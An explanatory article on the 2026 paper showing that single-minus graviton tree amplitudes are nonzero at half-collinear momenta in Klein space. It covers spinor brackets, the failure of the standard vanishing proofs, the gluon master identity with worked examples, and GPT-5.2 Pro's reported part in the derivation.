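# Nonzero single-minus graviton tree amplitudes and the part GPT-5.2 Pro played in finding them

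## What did the paper find, and what must a reader know to follow it?

*Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* is a theoretical physics paper from March 2026. It concerns processes involving gravitons, the quantum particles of gravity, in which one graviton spins one way about its direction of motion and all the others spin the opposite way about theirs. Physicists often state that the leading approximation gives zero for such processes. The paper contains a proof that the result is not zero when the particles' momenta line up in a special way, and a method for computing it for any number of gravitons. For one kind of decay involving n gravitons, it also contains a short formula, a product of n − 2 factors.

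OpenAI's announcement of 4 March, *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), lists five authors for the paper: Alfredo Guevara of the Institute for Advanced Study, Alexandru Lupsasca of Vanderbilt University and OpenAI, David Skinner of the University of Cambridge, Andrew Strominger of Harvard University, and Kevin Weil of OpenAI, who signed on the company's behalf. Lupsasca and Weil both worked for OpenAI, whose language model, GPT-5.2 Pro, did part of the derivation, and Lupsasca also wrote the announcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*, reported that Weil left OpenAI in April and started a company that automates drug chemistry.

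### Amplitudes and tree level

A scattering amplitude is a complex number for one particular process, specified by which particles come in and go out and with what momenta. Physicists compute the probability of the process from the squared magnitude of that number. To find the amplitude, they draw Feynman diagrams, which show how particles can join, split and exchange other particles between start and finish. They use fixed rules to turn each diagram into a term, then add the terms to get the amplitude. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026), by the same five authors, cites agreement between the method's predictions and experiment to 14 decimal places.

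A tree-level amplitude includes only diagrams that branch like a tree, without closed loops. It is the leading approximation, and diagrams with loops add quantum corrections. Physicists generally consider a theory's tree amplitudes, taken together, equivalent to the classical version of that theory. A tree-level result about gravitons therefore bears on Einstein's general relativity, and deriving it doesn't require a finished theory of quantum gravity.

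The graviton paper grew out of the gluon paper. Gluons carry the strong force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons. Gravitons would carry gravity in the same way, though no experiment has detected one. Both particles are massless, and theorists have usually found results for gluons first because gluon amplitudes are easier to compute.

### Helicity, and how physicists sort amplitudes by it

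A particle's helicity is its spin measured along its direction of motion. All observers agree on the helicity of a massless particle, because an observer would have to outrun light to see it reversed. A massless particle of spin s has only two possible helicities, +s and −s. *The SAGEX Review on Scattering Amplitudes, Chapter 1* (Brandhuber, Plefka and Travaglini, 2022) gives these as ±1 for gluons and ±2 for gravitons. Only the sign matters from here on.

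By convention, physicists count every particle as outgoing and reverse both the momentum and the helicity of any incoming one. Conservation of momentum then means that the n momenta add up to zero, and a single formula covers both two gravitons scattering into two and one graviton decaying into three. "Positive" and "negative" always refer to helicity under this convention, even for incoming particles.

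Physicists sort amplitudes by the number of negative-helicity particles. An all-plus amplitude has none, a single-minus amplitude has one, and an MHV amplitude has two. MHV stands for "maximally helicity violating", which reflects the view that a tree amplitude can have at most n − 2 positive helicities. Miller (2026), in *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory*, tabulates these classes for both gluons and gravitons. The tree-level row lists all-plus as zero, single-minus as zero "except 3-pt" (three particles), and MHV as the first nonzero class. A footnote to the text corrects the single-minus entry in light of the new results. *Gravitational scattering amplitudes in collinear and high-energy limits* (October 2026) still gives the older rule for gluons, without an exception.

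### Spinor brackets

A momentum has four components, the energy and the three components of ordinary momentum. For a massless particle they satisfy p² = 0, where p² is the energy squared minus the ordinary momentum squared, in units where light has speed 1. Carrying this condition through a long calculation is a nuisance. The remedy is to arrange the four components in a two-by-two matrix whose determinant equals p². A nonzero two-by-two matrix with zero determinant is always a column of two numbers times a row of two numbers, so for a massless particle

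p = λλ̃.

The pairs λ and λ̃ are called spinors. Any choice of them gives a massless momentum, so p² = 0 holds automatically.

Multiplying λ by some number and dividing λ̃ by the same number leaves p unchanged. Guevara and colleagues use this freedom to set the first entry of each λ to 1, and write for particle i

λ_i = (1, z_i),  λ̃_i = ω_i(1, z̃_i).

Three real numbers describe each particle. Two of them, z_i and z̃_i, fix its direction and are independent of each other despite the similar notation. The third, ω_i, sets the scale of its energy and is negative for an incoming particle.

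Two products of spinors do nearly all the work in this subject:

⟨ij⟩ = z_i − z_j,  [ij] = ω_iω_j(z̃_i − z̃_j).

Both change sign when i and j trade places. Multiplied together they give the square of the combined momentum of two particles,

(p_i + p_j)² = ⟨ij⟩[ij],

and squares like this one are what stand in the denominators of Feynman diagrams. (Anyone comparing sources should watch the signs: Brandhuber and colleagues define the brackets so that the same square is ⟨ij⟩[ji].)

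In an example with four gravitons, gravitons 1, 2 and 3 are outgoing, graviton 4 is incoming, and only graviton 4 has negative helicity.

| Graviton | ω | z̃ | λ̃ = ω(1, z̃) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | −5 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | (1, 5) | 1 |
| 4 | −3 | 2 | (−3, −6) | 0 |

Momentum conservation here requires the four λ̃ to sum to zero, which they do: 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 0 and 0 + 1 + 5 − 6 = 0. It also requires them to sum to zero after each is multiplied by its own z, which they do too: 4(1, 0) − 5(1, 1) + (1, 5) = (0, 0).

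For gravitons 1 and 2, ⟨12⟩ = 4 − (−5) = 9 and [12] = 0 − 1 = −1, so (p_1 + p_2)² = −9. The matrices give the same answer. Graviton 1's matrix has rows (1, 0) and (4, 0), and graviton 2's has rows (1, 1) and (−5, −5). Their sum has rows (2, 1) and (−1, −5), so its determinant is −10 + 1 = −9. Since all four momenta add up to zero, gravitons 3 and 4 must also give −9, and they do, with ⟨34⟩ = 1 and [34] = −9. The remaining square brackets are [13] = −5, [14] = 6, [23] = −4 and [24] = 3.

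Momentum conservation does not fix the overall size of the z column. Halving all four values of z halves every ⟨ij⟩, but momentum still balances and no [ij] changes. If all four values shrink to zero, every ⟨ij⟩ vanishes while the six square brackets keep their values. Guevara and colleagues call this alignment half-collinear, and the single-minus amplitudes turn out to be nonzero there.

### Klein space

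The table could not describe gravitons in our own spacetime. In Minkowski space, the flat spacetime of special relativity with one time and three space directions, λ̃ is the complex conjugate of λ, up to a sign, when the momentum is real. The brackets ⟨ij⟩ and [ij] are therefore either both zero or both nonzero. To make one zero without the other, a theorist can use complex momenta, or keep the momenta real and change the spacetime.

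Klein space is the result of changing the spacetime. It is flat, with two time directions and two space directions, and *Singularity Structure of the Four Point Celestial Leaf Amplitudes* (2024) has its measure of distance as

ds² = −(dX⁰)² − (dX¹)² + (dX²)² + (dX³)².

The two-by-two matrices show why real spinors belong there. For a real matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is

ad − bc = ¼[(a + d)² + (b − c)² − (a − d)² − (b + c)²],

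which has two squares with a plus sign and two with a minus sign. Real spinors therefore describe massless particles in a world with two times, and in that world λ and λ̃ have nothing to do with each other.

Theorists use Klein space as a place to calculate, without believing that the universe has a second time direction. They have long used Euclidean space, which has four space directions and no time, in much the same way. Atanasov, Ball and colleagues, who named Klein space after the mathematician Felix Klein, compare the two in *(2,2) Scattering and the Celestial Torus* (2021). In Euclidean space, p² is a sum of four squares, so no real massless particle can have nonzero momentum. In Klein space such particles can exist, and three of them can interact without all moving along one line, which is impossible in Minkowski space. The group of rotations and boosts in Klein space also splits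 into two independent halves, one acting on λ and the other on λ̃. According to *Celestial Amplitudes as AdS-Witten Diagrams* (2022), modern amplitude calculations take place in Klein space at least implicitly, because they vary λ and λ̃ independently.

Klein space has no separate past and future at infinity, so the difference between incoming and outgoing particles is not absolute. Atanasov and colleagues describe scattering there as a set of particles that come in and turn into nothing. When Guevara and colleagues speak of one particle "decaying" into others, they mean that in some frame of reference one ω is negative and the rest are positive. Getting back to Minkowski space requires analytic continuation, which means extending a formula to complex values of its variables and then evaluating it at new real ones. The five authors expect single-minus amplitudes to exist for complex momenta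 as well. In the gluon paper, however, they left the continuation as a question for later, so a nonzero amplitude in Klein space is not yet a prediction for any detector.

### Why short formulas matter

The number of Feynman diagrams grows very fast as gluons are added. Brandhuber and colleagues count 4 tree diagrams for two gluons turning into two, 2,485 for two turning into five, and 224,449,225 for two turning into nine. Even so, the formulas for some amplitudes stay simple.

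Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found the most famous case in the 1980s. They had first pushed through a gluon calculation by brute force, diagram by diagram, and soon afterwards, as *TASI Lectures on Scattering Amplitudes* (2017) recounts, they realized that for MHV amplitudes the mountain of algebra collapses into a single expression. In the notation of the 2026 papers, with gluons r and s negative and the rest positive, it reads

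A_n = i ⟨rs⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⋯⟨n1⟩) × δ⁴(p_1 + ⋯ + p_n).

The last factor enforces momentum conservation. The formula gives the amplitude for one cyclic ordering of the gluons. Gluons carry a charge called colour, and the full amplitude is a sum over orderings, each weighted by a factor that depends on the colours. If the four particles of the table were gluons, with 3 and 4 negative, the numerator would be ⟨34⟩⁴ = 1 and the denominator 9 × (−6) × 1 × (−4) = 216, so the amplitude would be i/216 times the momentum-conserving factor. For eleven gluons, the denominator is a product of just eleven brackets. Parke and Taylor conjectured the formula, and *Tales of 1001 Gluons* (2016) credits the proof to Frits Berends and Walter Giele, who used a recursion to build larger amplitudes from smaller ones. The graviton paper relies on a version of the same recursion.

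Edward Witten traced the formula's simplicity to geometry. In the coordinates of Roger Penrose's twistor space, an MHV amplitude is nonzero only when the points representing its particles lie on a straight line. According to Brandhuber and colleagues, that observation led to closed formulas for all the tree amplitudes of a supersymmetric relative of the gluon theory, and to a new kind of diagram built from whole MHV amplitudes. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study, described this pattern in a comment for OpenAI's announcement of the gluon paper, *GPT-5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026). He wrote that simple formulas often "send us on a journey towards uncovering and understanding deep new structures". He also called the search for them fiddly and something that computers might automate.

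### Delta functions and distributions

The factor δ⁴ in the Parke–Taylor formula is a product of four delta functions, one for each component of momentum. A delta function δ(x) is zero for every x except x = 0, and yet the area under it is not zero. No ordinary function behaves like that. The way to picture it is as the limit of a spike such as

2ε/(x² + ε²),

where ε is a small positive number. With ε = 0.001 the spike is 2,000 high at x = 0 and has fallen to about 0.002 at x = 1. As ε shrinks the spike gets taller and thinner, but the area under it stays at exactly 2π. (Most textbooks scale the area to 1. The 2026 papers keep 2π, which saves writing that factor over and over.)

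This particular spike also appears in Feynman diagrams. It equals i times the difference between 1/(x + iε) and 1/(x − iε), and the Feynman rules attach a factor 1/(p² + iε) to every internal line. Physicists drop the ε wherever p² is not zero, because it doesn't affect the final result, but they have to keep it at p² = 0.

A delta function is the standard example of a distribution, an object that has meaning only under an integral. Multiplying δ(x) by a smooth function f(x) and integrating over x gives 2πf(0), but δ(x) itself has no sensible value at x = 0. Every amplitude is a distribution in this sense, because it contains the four delta functions of momentum conservation. Usually, though, removing them leaves an ordinary function that can be evaluated at any momenta that satisfy conservation.

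Single-minus amplitudes contain more delta functions than that. For n particles there are n + 1, of which n − 1 set ⟨1a⟩ to zero for every other particle a, and two impose what remains of momentum conservation. With three particles the total is four, the same as for any other amplitude, and this is the exception that Miller's table already allowed. With four or more, the extra delta functions make the amplitude zero except on a thin slice of the momenta that balance. For the table's four gravitons, with z = 4, −5, 1 and 0, the single-minus amplitude is zero, and it stays zero even if the z column shrinks by a factor of a million. But in an integral over a range of momenta that includes the aligned case, the delta functions contribute a finite amount, whereas an ordinary function that was nonzero only on the slice would contribute nothing. A single-minus amplitude can therefore be zero for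 generic momenta without being zero everywhere.

Removing all the delta functions and the helicity-dependent factors from the amplitude leaves the stripped amplitude M, an ordinary function of the λ̃ alone. For the four gravitons above, M is a number built from the six square brackets.

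## Why were these amplitudes thought to vanish, and where does the argument fail?

Textbooks prove in a few lines that single-minus tree amplitudes vanish for four or more particles, and the proofs are correct for generic momenta. But each proof relies on some bracket ⟨ij⟩ being nonzero, so none covers the aligned momenta described above.

### Counting momenta

The usual proof, which *Scattering Amplitudes in Quantum Field Theory* (2023) gives for gluons, starts from polarization vectors. A gluon's polarization vector ε describes the direction in which its field oscillates. Every term in the amplitude contains each of the n polarization vectors once. Because the amplitude is a single number, each of these vectors must be dotted with either a momentum or another polarization vector.

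If particle n has negative helicity and every other particle a has positive helicity, the polarization vectors are

ε_a⁺ = √2 r λ̃_a / ⟨ra⟩,  ε_n⁻ = √2 λ_n r̃ / [r̃n].

Here r and r̃ are reference spinors, which can be anything that doesn't make a denominator zero. Changing them adds to each polarization vector a multiple of that particle's own momentum, which doesn't change the amplitude.

The dot product of two such vectors is, up to a constant, the angle bracket of their left-hand spinors times the square bracket of their right-hand ones. Leaving out the denominators,

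ε_a⁺·ε_b⁺ ∝ ⟨rr⟩[ab] = 0,  ε_a⁺·ε_n⁻ ∝ ⟨rn⟩[ar̃].

The product of two positive-helicity vectors is zero because the bracket of a spinor with itself is zero. The mixed product also vanishes if r = λ_n, the spinor of the negative-helicity particle. With that choice, every product of two polarization vectors is zero, so each of the n vectors has to pair with a momentum.

There are too few momenta to pair one with every polarization vector. The momenta come from the vertices, the points of a diagram where lines meet. In the gluon rules listed in *Scattering Amplitudes* (2013), a vertex joining three lines supplies one momentum per term and a vertex joining four lines supplies none. A tree diagram with n external lines has at most n − 2 vertices, so each term has at most n − 2 momenta for n polarization vectors. Every term must then contain a product of two polarization vectors, and every such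 product is zero. *TASI Lectures on Scattering Amplitudes* derives the same limit from units alone. An n-gluon amplitude has the dimension of mass to the power 4 − n, and each of the at most n − 3 internal lines contributes two powers of momentum to the denominator, so the numerator has at most n − 2 powers of momentum.

A graviton's polarization is a product of two copies of the gluon vector, so n gravitons have 2n vectors to pair off. Each vertex in Einstein's theory supplies two momenta, however many lines meet there, so a diagram has at most 2(n − 2) = 2n − 4 momenta. With four gravitons, there are eight polarization vectors and at most four momenta. *Pure connection formalism for gravity* (2012) contains the same argument in a different formulation of general relativity, where each graviton carries three copies of a reference spinor and each vertex supplies up to three momenta. There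 are then 3n reference spinors and at most 3(n − 2) momenta, so the amplitude again vanishes.

### Where the choice of reference spinor fails

Setting r = λ_n puts ⟨na⟩ in the denominator of every positive-helicity polarization vector. For the four gravitons in the table, these denominators are ⟨41⟩ = −4, ⟨42⟩ = 5 and ⟨43⟩ = −1. Shrinking the z column by a factor of a million makes the polarization vectors a million times larger, but they stay finite and the proof still works. The proof fails when the z column is exactly zero, because it then divides by zero.

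In his 1996 lectures, *Calculating Scattering Amplitudes Efficiently*, Lance Dixon warned students for this reason not to use a particle's own momentum as its reference. When all the λ are proportional, λ_n is, up to scale, every particle's own spinor. In *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues identify this as the loophole for gravitons, as they had for gluons.

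A different r can still be chosen at the aligned momenta, but this changes the count. Products of two positive-helicity vectors still vanish, while the negative-helicity gluon's vector can now pair with a positive-helicity one. That leaves n − 2 of the n vectors, exactly as many as the available momenta. For gravitons, both copies of the negative-helicity vector can pair with positive-helicity ones, which leaves 2n − 4 vectors, again exactly as many as the available momenta. The count therefore no longer forces the amplitude to vanish, but it doesn't show that the amplitude is nonzero.

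The choice r = λ_n fails if even one ⟨an⟩ is zero. But according to the gluon paper, an induction on the number of particles shows that the amplitude can be nonzero only where all the ⟨ij⟩ are zero.

Supersymmetry, a hypothetical symmetry that pairs every boson with a fermion, provides another proof. Bern, Dixon and colleagues, in *One-Loop n-Point Helicity Amplitudes in (Self-Dual) Gravity* (1998), relied on it. It works even for ordinary gravity, because the fermionic partners never enter tree diagrams whose external particles are all bosons. The symmetry leads to one equation for each positive-helicity particle a,

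⟨an⟩ × (amplitude) = 0,

and dividing by ⟨an⟩ gives zero. But the equation x f(x) = 0 has a solution that is not zero everywhere, namely f(x) = δ(x). Taken together, the n − 1 equations allow an amplitude proportional to the product of all the δ(⟨an⟩), which is the form that the 2026 papers found. *Two-Loop n-Point Identical Helicity Amplitude for Gravity* (2026), from November, still lists the reference-spinor and supersymmetry proofs, but restricts them to "generic kinematics".

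### The factor of P²

Miller's proof that the amplitudes vanish shows the diagrams cancelling. It starts with n − 1 positive-helicity gravitons merging into a single line with momentum P = p_1 + ⋯ + p_{n−1}, where P² need not yet be zero. Physicists call the sum of all tree diagrams for this process an off-shell current. To turn it into an amplitude, they multiply it by P², which removes the merged line's factor of 1/P², and then set P² = 0 because the nth graviton is massless.

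In most theories the current contains a factor of 1/P² that cancels the P² multiplying it, leaving a finite result. Here each diagram has that factor, but it drops out of their sum, and only brackets ⟨ij⟩ remain in the denominators. For generic momenta the current is therefore finite at P² = 0, and multiplying it by P² gives zero.

With four gravitons there are three diagrams, which differ in which two of gravitons 1, 2 and 3 join first. For the numbers in the table, in the normalization of the graviton paper, they contribute

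[34]²[12]/⟨12⟩ = 81 × (−1/9) = −9,
[24]²[13]/⟨13⟩ = 9 × (−5/3) = −15,
[14]²[23]/⟨23⟩ = 36 × (2/3) = 24.

None of the three is zero, but their sum is. The current itself comes to −1.

If the z column shrinks to a tenth of its size, the contributions become −90, −150 and 240. They still cancel, but the current grows to −100. At z = 0 the current is infinite and P² is zero, so their product has no definite value. Miller points out this gap right after giving the proof.

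### How a pole leaves a delta function behind

Finding the value at z = 0 requires the small ε that the Feynman rules attach to every internal line. With it, a pole splits into two parts:

1/(x + iε) = x/(x² + ε²) − iε/(x² + ε²).

As ε shrinks, the first part approaches 1/x everywhere except at x = 0, where it is zero. The second part is −i/2 times the spike 2ε/(x² + ε²) from the discussion of delta functions, so it becomes −(i/2)δ(x).

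A small example shows how that part can survive when everything else cancels. Take the sum a_1/b_2 + a_2/b_1, with the condition a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 = 0. Over a common denominator it is (a_1b_1 + a_2b_2)/(b_1b_2), which is zero, much as the three diagrams add up to zero. Now let a_1 = a_2 = 1, so that b_1 = −b_2, and write b for b_2. With ε restored, the sum is

1/(b + iε) + 1/(−b + iε) = −2iε/(b² + ε²) → −iδ(b).

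For ε = 0.001 this is about −0.002i at b = 1 and −2,000i at b = 0. The two terms cancel everywhere except at b = 0, where they leave a delta function.

If a_2 is −1 instead, then b_1 = b_2 = b and the sum is 1/(b + iε) − 1/(b + iε), which is zero. So the signs of a_1 and a_2 determine whether there is a remainder. In the gluon paper, Guevara and colleagues extend this identity to any number of terms, with products of square brackets in place of the a's, which is why the signs of square brackets matter so much in their results.

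Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues (2026) observe in *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* that every tree amplitude in Klein space, including the MHV amplitudes, acquires such remainders at the aligned momenta. An MHV amplitude also has an ordinary part, a ratio of brackets such as the Parke–Taylor formula, and people normally quote only that part. Single-minus amplitudes are unusual because their ordinary part vanishes, leaving only the delta-function part.

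The same paper explains why BCFW recursion, a standard method dating from 2005, could not have produced these amplitudes. The method shifts some of the momenta by a complex variable and reconstructs the amplitude from the isolated values of that variable at which an internal p² becomes zero. When every ⟨ij⟩ is zero, p² is zero for all values of the variable, so there are no isolated values to use. The method also discards ε from the start.

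*Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4* (2026) obtains the same four-gluon amplitude from a calculation in anti-de Sitter space, a curved spacetime. The coefficient of a certain pole in that calculation reproduces the flat-space amplitude. The coefficient vanishes for generic momenta but becomes singular at the aligned momenta, where it equals the gluon paper's single-minus amplitude once ε is included. This supports the gluon result for four particles but does not test the graviton formulas.

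### The half-collinear regime and the stripped amplitude

In the half-collinear regime every ⟨ij⟩ is zero, so all the z_i are equal, while the ω_i and z̃_i can take any values that conserve momentum. Since the amplitude ℳ_n can be nonzero only there, Guevara and colleagues write it as

ℳ_n = i^(2−n) M_{1⋯n} × δ(z_1 − z_n) ⋯ δ(z_{n−1} − z_n) × δ²(λ̃_1 + ⋯ + λ̃_n).

Of the n + 1 delta functions described earlier, n − 1 enforce the alignment, and the other two, written together as δ², enforce the rest of momentum conservation. Swapping any two gravitons leaves the stripped amplitude M_{1⋯n} unchanged, even if one of them is the negative-helicity graviton.

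This short form depends on having set the first entry of every λ to 1. Without that choice there is an extra factor,

⟨rn⟩^(n+3) / (⟨r1⟩³⟨r2⟩³ ⋯ ⟨r,n−1⟩³),

where r is again a reference spinor, and the delta functions contain ⟨an⟩ and the sum of the ⟨ri⟩λ̃_i. The powers follow from helicity. Multiplying λ_n by a positive number t and dividing λ̃_n by t leaves the momentum alone, but it has to multiply the amplitude by t⁴, because graviton n has helicity −2. The numerator contributes n + 3 powers of t. The n − 1 alignment delta functions take away one power each, since δ(tx) = δ(x)/t, and four are left.

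### Three particles

The three-graviton amplitude with one negative helicity was already known to be nonzero. If three massless momenta add up to zero, then (p_1 + p_2)² = p_3² = 0, and the same holds for the other pairs. So ⟨ij⟩[ij] = 0 for each pair, and either all the angle brackets or all the square brackets must vanish. The single-minus amplitude is nonzero in the first case, where the momenta are half-collinear.

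Miller's calculation shows why the P² proof does not apply. The current for two gravitons is proportional to [12]/⟨12⟩, and P² = ⟨12⟩[12]. When the two are multiplied, ⟨12⟩ cancels and leaves [12]², so no factor of zero remains.

A change of variables turns this into a stripped amplitude. Momentum conservation requires the λ̃_i to sum to zero, and also the z_iλ̃_i. Using the first condition, the second becomes

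(z_1 − z_3)λ̃_1 + (z_2 − z_3)λ̃_2 = 0.

These are two equations for the two differences of z, and their determinant is [12] up to a sign. If [12] is not zero, both differences have to be. The corresponding delta functions equal δ(z_1 − z_3)δ(z_2 − z_3) divided by |[12]|, just as δ(2x) is half of δ(x). Hence

M_123 = [12]²/|[12]| = |[12]|,

which is the value in the graviton paper. For three gravitons, then, conservation of momentum brings about the alignment by itself. For n gravitons alignment adds n − 3 further conditions. In the four-graviton example there is one, and it sets the overall size of the z column to zero.

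### Witten's remark of 2003

Edward Witten came close to the loophole more than twenty years earlier, in *Perturbative Gauge Theory As A String Theory In Twistor Space*. He proposed that an amplitude with q negative-helicity gluons and l loops is nonzero only when the points representing its particles lie on a curve of degree q − 1 + l. An MHV tree amplitude has q = 2 and l = 0, so its curve has degree 1, the straight line mentioned earlier. A single-minus tree amplitude has q = 1 and l = 0, so its curve has degree 0, which is a single point. All the λ must then be proportional, which is the half-collinear condition.

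Witten nevertheless concluded that these amplitudes must vanish for four or more gluons. If all the λ are proportional, every product p_i·p_j is zero, and Witten assumed that a nontrivial amplitude must depend on these products. The new amplitudes depend instead on the square brackets, which in Klein space can be nonzero even when every p_i·p_j is zero. Witten was working in Klein space and allowed this exception for three gluons. However, he could not confirm by a direct Fourier transform that the three-gluon amplitude sits at a single point, and wrote that the reason was unclear. The gluon paper cites his remark about the point in a footnote.

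### Real momenta in ordinary spacetime

In Minkowski space, the half-collinear regime exists for real particles only in a degenerate form. There, λ̃ is the complex conjugate of λ, up to a sign, so when every ⟨ij⟩ is zero, every [ij] is too, and all the particles move along one line. The stripped amplitude is built from the square brackets, so it is also zero. In the simplest case, M_123 = |[12]| = 0. Witten added that for three particles, the phase space, the range of final states available to the process, also vanishes.

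Therefore, no experiment could measure these amplitudes directly. Guevara and colleagues expect them to be nonzero for complex momenta too, but Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues hold that they are zero as functions of complex variables, as previously thought, and that the delta functions appear only when the momenta are restricted to real values in Klein space.

Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues do not think this makes the amplitudes unimportant. The three-particle amplitude cannot occur for real particles in Minkowski space either, yet BCFW recursion builds all the other gluon tree amplitudes from it, including ones that physicists use for real collisions. This is a good precedent, but nobody has yet shown that single-minus amplitudes with four or more particles are similarly useful. Their role in the full theory is still an open question in the gluon paper.

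## What had the gluon paper shown a month earlier?

The gluon paper of February 2026 exploited the loophole first and supplied most of the method for gravitons. At the aligned momenta, the gluon amplitude has the same form as the graviton one, with a stripped amplitude A in place of M:

𝒜_n = i^(2−n) A_{1⋯n} × δ(z_1 − z_2) ⋯ δ(z_1 − z_n) × δ²(λ̃_1 + ⋯ + λ̃_n).

The negative-helicity gluon is number 1 here, whereas the graviton paper puts the negative-helicity particle last.

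A is simpler than M because it depends only on the signs of square brackets, as the three-particle case shows. A three-gluon vertex has one factor of [12] where the graviton vertex has two, so the calculation that gave M_123 = [12]²/|[12]| now gives [12]/|[12]|. This is the sign of [12], which the paper writes as sg_12.

### One ordering at a time

According to *Perturbiner methods in scattering amplitudes* (2026), standard diagram calculations had reached only about six gluons by 1987, apart from the Parke–Taylor formula. Physicists then learned to separate the colours from the rest of the calculation and work on one cyclic ordering of the gluons at a time. Within an ordering, only neighbours can merge. Gluon 2 can merge with gluon 3, or with the merged pair of 3 and 4, but not with 4 alone, because 3 is between them.

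Berends and Giele's recursion builds the off-shell current for a row of gluons from the currents for shorter rows. In the full theory, as *Multi-Parton Amplitudes in Gauge Theories* explains, the off-shell gluon attaches to the others through a vertex with either three or four lines, and each of the other lines is the current of a shorter row. When all the gluons in the row have positive helicity, the recursion reduces to that of self-dual Yang–Mills theory, a simplified gluon theory that needs only three-line vertices. This recursion cuts the row in two at every possible place, multiplies the currents of the two pieces by a square bracket, adds the results and divides by P² + iε, where P is the total momentum of the row.

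For an example, take four gluons, with gluon 1 incoming.

| Gluon | λ̃ | z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−3, −4) | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | −3 |
| 4 | (1, 3) | 1 |

The brackets between neighbours are [12] = −4, [23] = −1, [34] = −2 and [41] = −5, and [24] = −3. The row 2, 3, 4 can split in two places. A bracket such as [2,34] means the bracket of λ̃_2 with λ̃_3 + λ̃_4, which is [23] + [24] = −4. Similarly, [23,4] = −5. The current for two neighbours is just one over their angle bracket, so before the division by P² the two splits contribute

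[2,34]/⟨34⟩ = −4/(−4) = 1,
[23,4]/⟨23⟩ = −5/5 = −1.

They cancel, just as the three graviton diagrams did. A row can split in fewer ways than an unordered set, and the difference grows quickly with size. There are 4 ways to split a row of five gluons in two, and 15 ways to split a set of five gravitons in two.

### The master identity

At the aligned momenta both denominators are zero, and the small ε decides what is left. The gluon paper's main tool for finding the remainder is what it calls the master identity. For any k numbers a_1, …, a_k and variables b_1, …, b_k,

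δ(a_1b_1 + ⋯ + a_kb_k) × Σ_i a_i / ∏_{j≠i}(b_j + iε)
= i^(1−k) [Θ(a_1)⋯Θ(a_k) − Θ(−a_1)⋯Θ(−a_k)] δ(b_1)⋯δ(b_k).

The step function Θ(x) is 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x. Each term on the left has k − 1 poles, and all the poles meet where every b is zero. Everywhere else the terms cancel, as they did in the earlier two-term example. Where the poles meet, the terms leave a product of delta functions if all the a's have the same sign. Otherwise both products of step functions are zero, and so is the sum.

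With two terms the identity was already well known:

[a_1/(b_2 + iε) + a_2/(b_1 + iε)] δ(a_1b_1 + a_2b_2) = −(i/2)[sg(a_1) + sg(a_2)] δ(b_1)δ(b_2).

To prove the general version, the paper treats each b as an energy and takes a Fourier transform, which replaces energies with times. Each pole becomes a step function in time. The sum over i then becomes the derivative of a product of step functions, so its integral depends only on the endpoints. One endpoint gives the product of the Θ(a_i) and the other the product of the Θ(−a_i), with a minus sign between them.

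The four-gluon amplitude follows from the two-term case. Take b_1 = (p_2 + p_3)² and b_2 = (p_3 + p_4)². The two contributions above have the required form if a_1 = [34][2,34] = 8 and a_2 = [23][23,4] = 5, and the condition a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 = 0 is the requirement that P² be zero. Rewriting the delta functions in terms of the z's cancels the sizes of all the brackets, and what survives is

A_1234 = ½[sg(a_1) + sg(a_2)] = ½(1 + 1) = 1.

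Momentum conservation gives [2,34] = [12] and [23,4] = [41], so the same result for arbitrary aligned momenta is

A_1234 = ½(sg_12 sg_34 + sg_23 sg_41),

which is the formula in the gluon paper.

Exchanging the momenta of gluons 2 and 3 makes a_1 = 3 and a_2 = −5. The signs now differ, so the amplitude is zero. The particles and their momenta are the same as before, and only the positions of two particles in the colour ordering have changed.

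### From 32 terms to one product

The expressions grow fast beyond four gluons. The five-gluon amplitude has 8 terms, each a product of three signs. The six-gluon amplitude has 32 terms, each a product of four signs, many of them involving composite brackets such as [12,34]. The paper prints all 32 terms and remarks that a more concise formula is clearly needed.

It finds one by restricting the momenta. In the region it calls R_1, gluon 1 decays into all the others, which means that in some frame of reference only ω_1 is negative. (Equivalently, if one draws the λ̃'s as arrows in a plane, a straight line through the origin separates λ̃_1 from all the others.) In R_1 the 32 terms reduce to a single product of four factors. The same pattern holds for any number of gluons, and the general formula is

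A_{1⋯n} = ∏_{m=2}^{n−1} ½(sg_{m,m+1} + sg_{1,2⋯m}).

Each factor is the average of two signs, so it is +1 or −1 if the signs are the same and 0 if they differ. The amplitude is the product of these factors, so it can only be +1, −1 or 0. In the four-gluon example, both factors are ½(−1 − 1) = −1, and their product is 1. If the momenta of gluons 2 and 3 are exchanged, the first factor becomes ½(1 − 1) = 0, and so does the amplitude.

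The amplitude can also be found without computing brackets. Because momentum is conserved, z̃_1 is the average of the outgoing gluons' z̃'s, weighted by their ω's. The method is to go through the outgoing gluons in order, keeping a running average of z̃ with the same weights. Whenever the running average is below z̃_1, the next gluon must have a larger z̃ than the current one, and whenever it is above, the next must have a smaller z̃. If any step breaks this rule, the amplitude is zero. Otherwise, each step up contributes a factor of −1 and each step down a factor of +1. In the example, z̃_1 is 4/3 and the outgoing values are 0, 1 and 3. Both steps go up, from running averages of 0 and ½, which are below 4/3, so the amplitude is 1. In the order 1, 0, 3, the first step goes down although the running average is 1, also below 4/3, so the amplitude is zero.

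The amplitude stays constant as the momenta vary, until a bracket changes sign. The paper calls the regions of constant value chambers. If gluon 3 keeps ω = 1 but its z̃ varies, with gluon 1 adjusting to conserve momentum, the amplitude takes these values:

| z̃_3 | below −3 | −3 to 0 | 0 to 3 | 3 to 6 | above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A_1234 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

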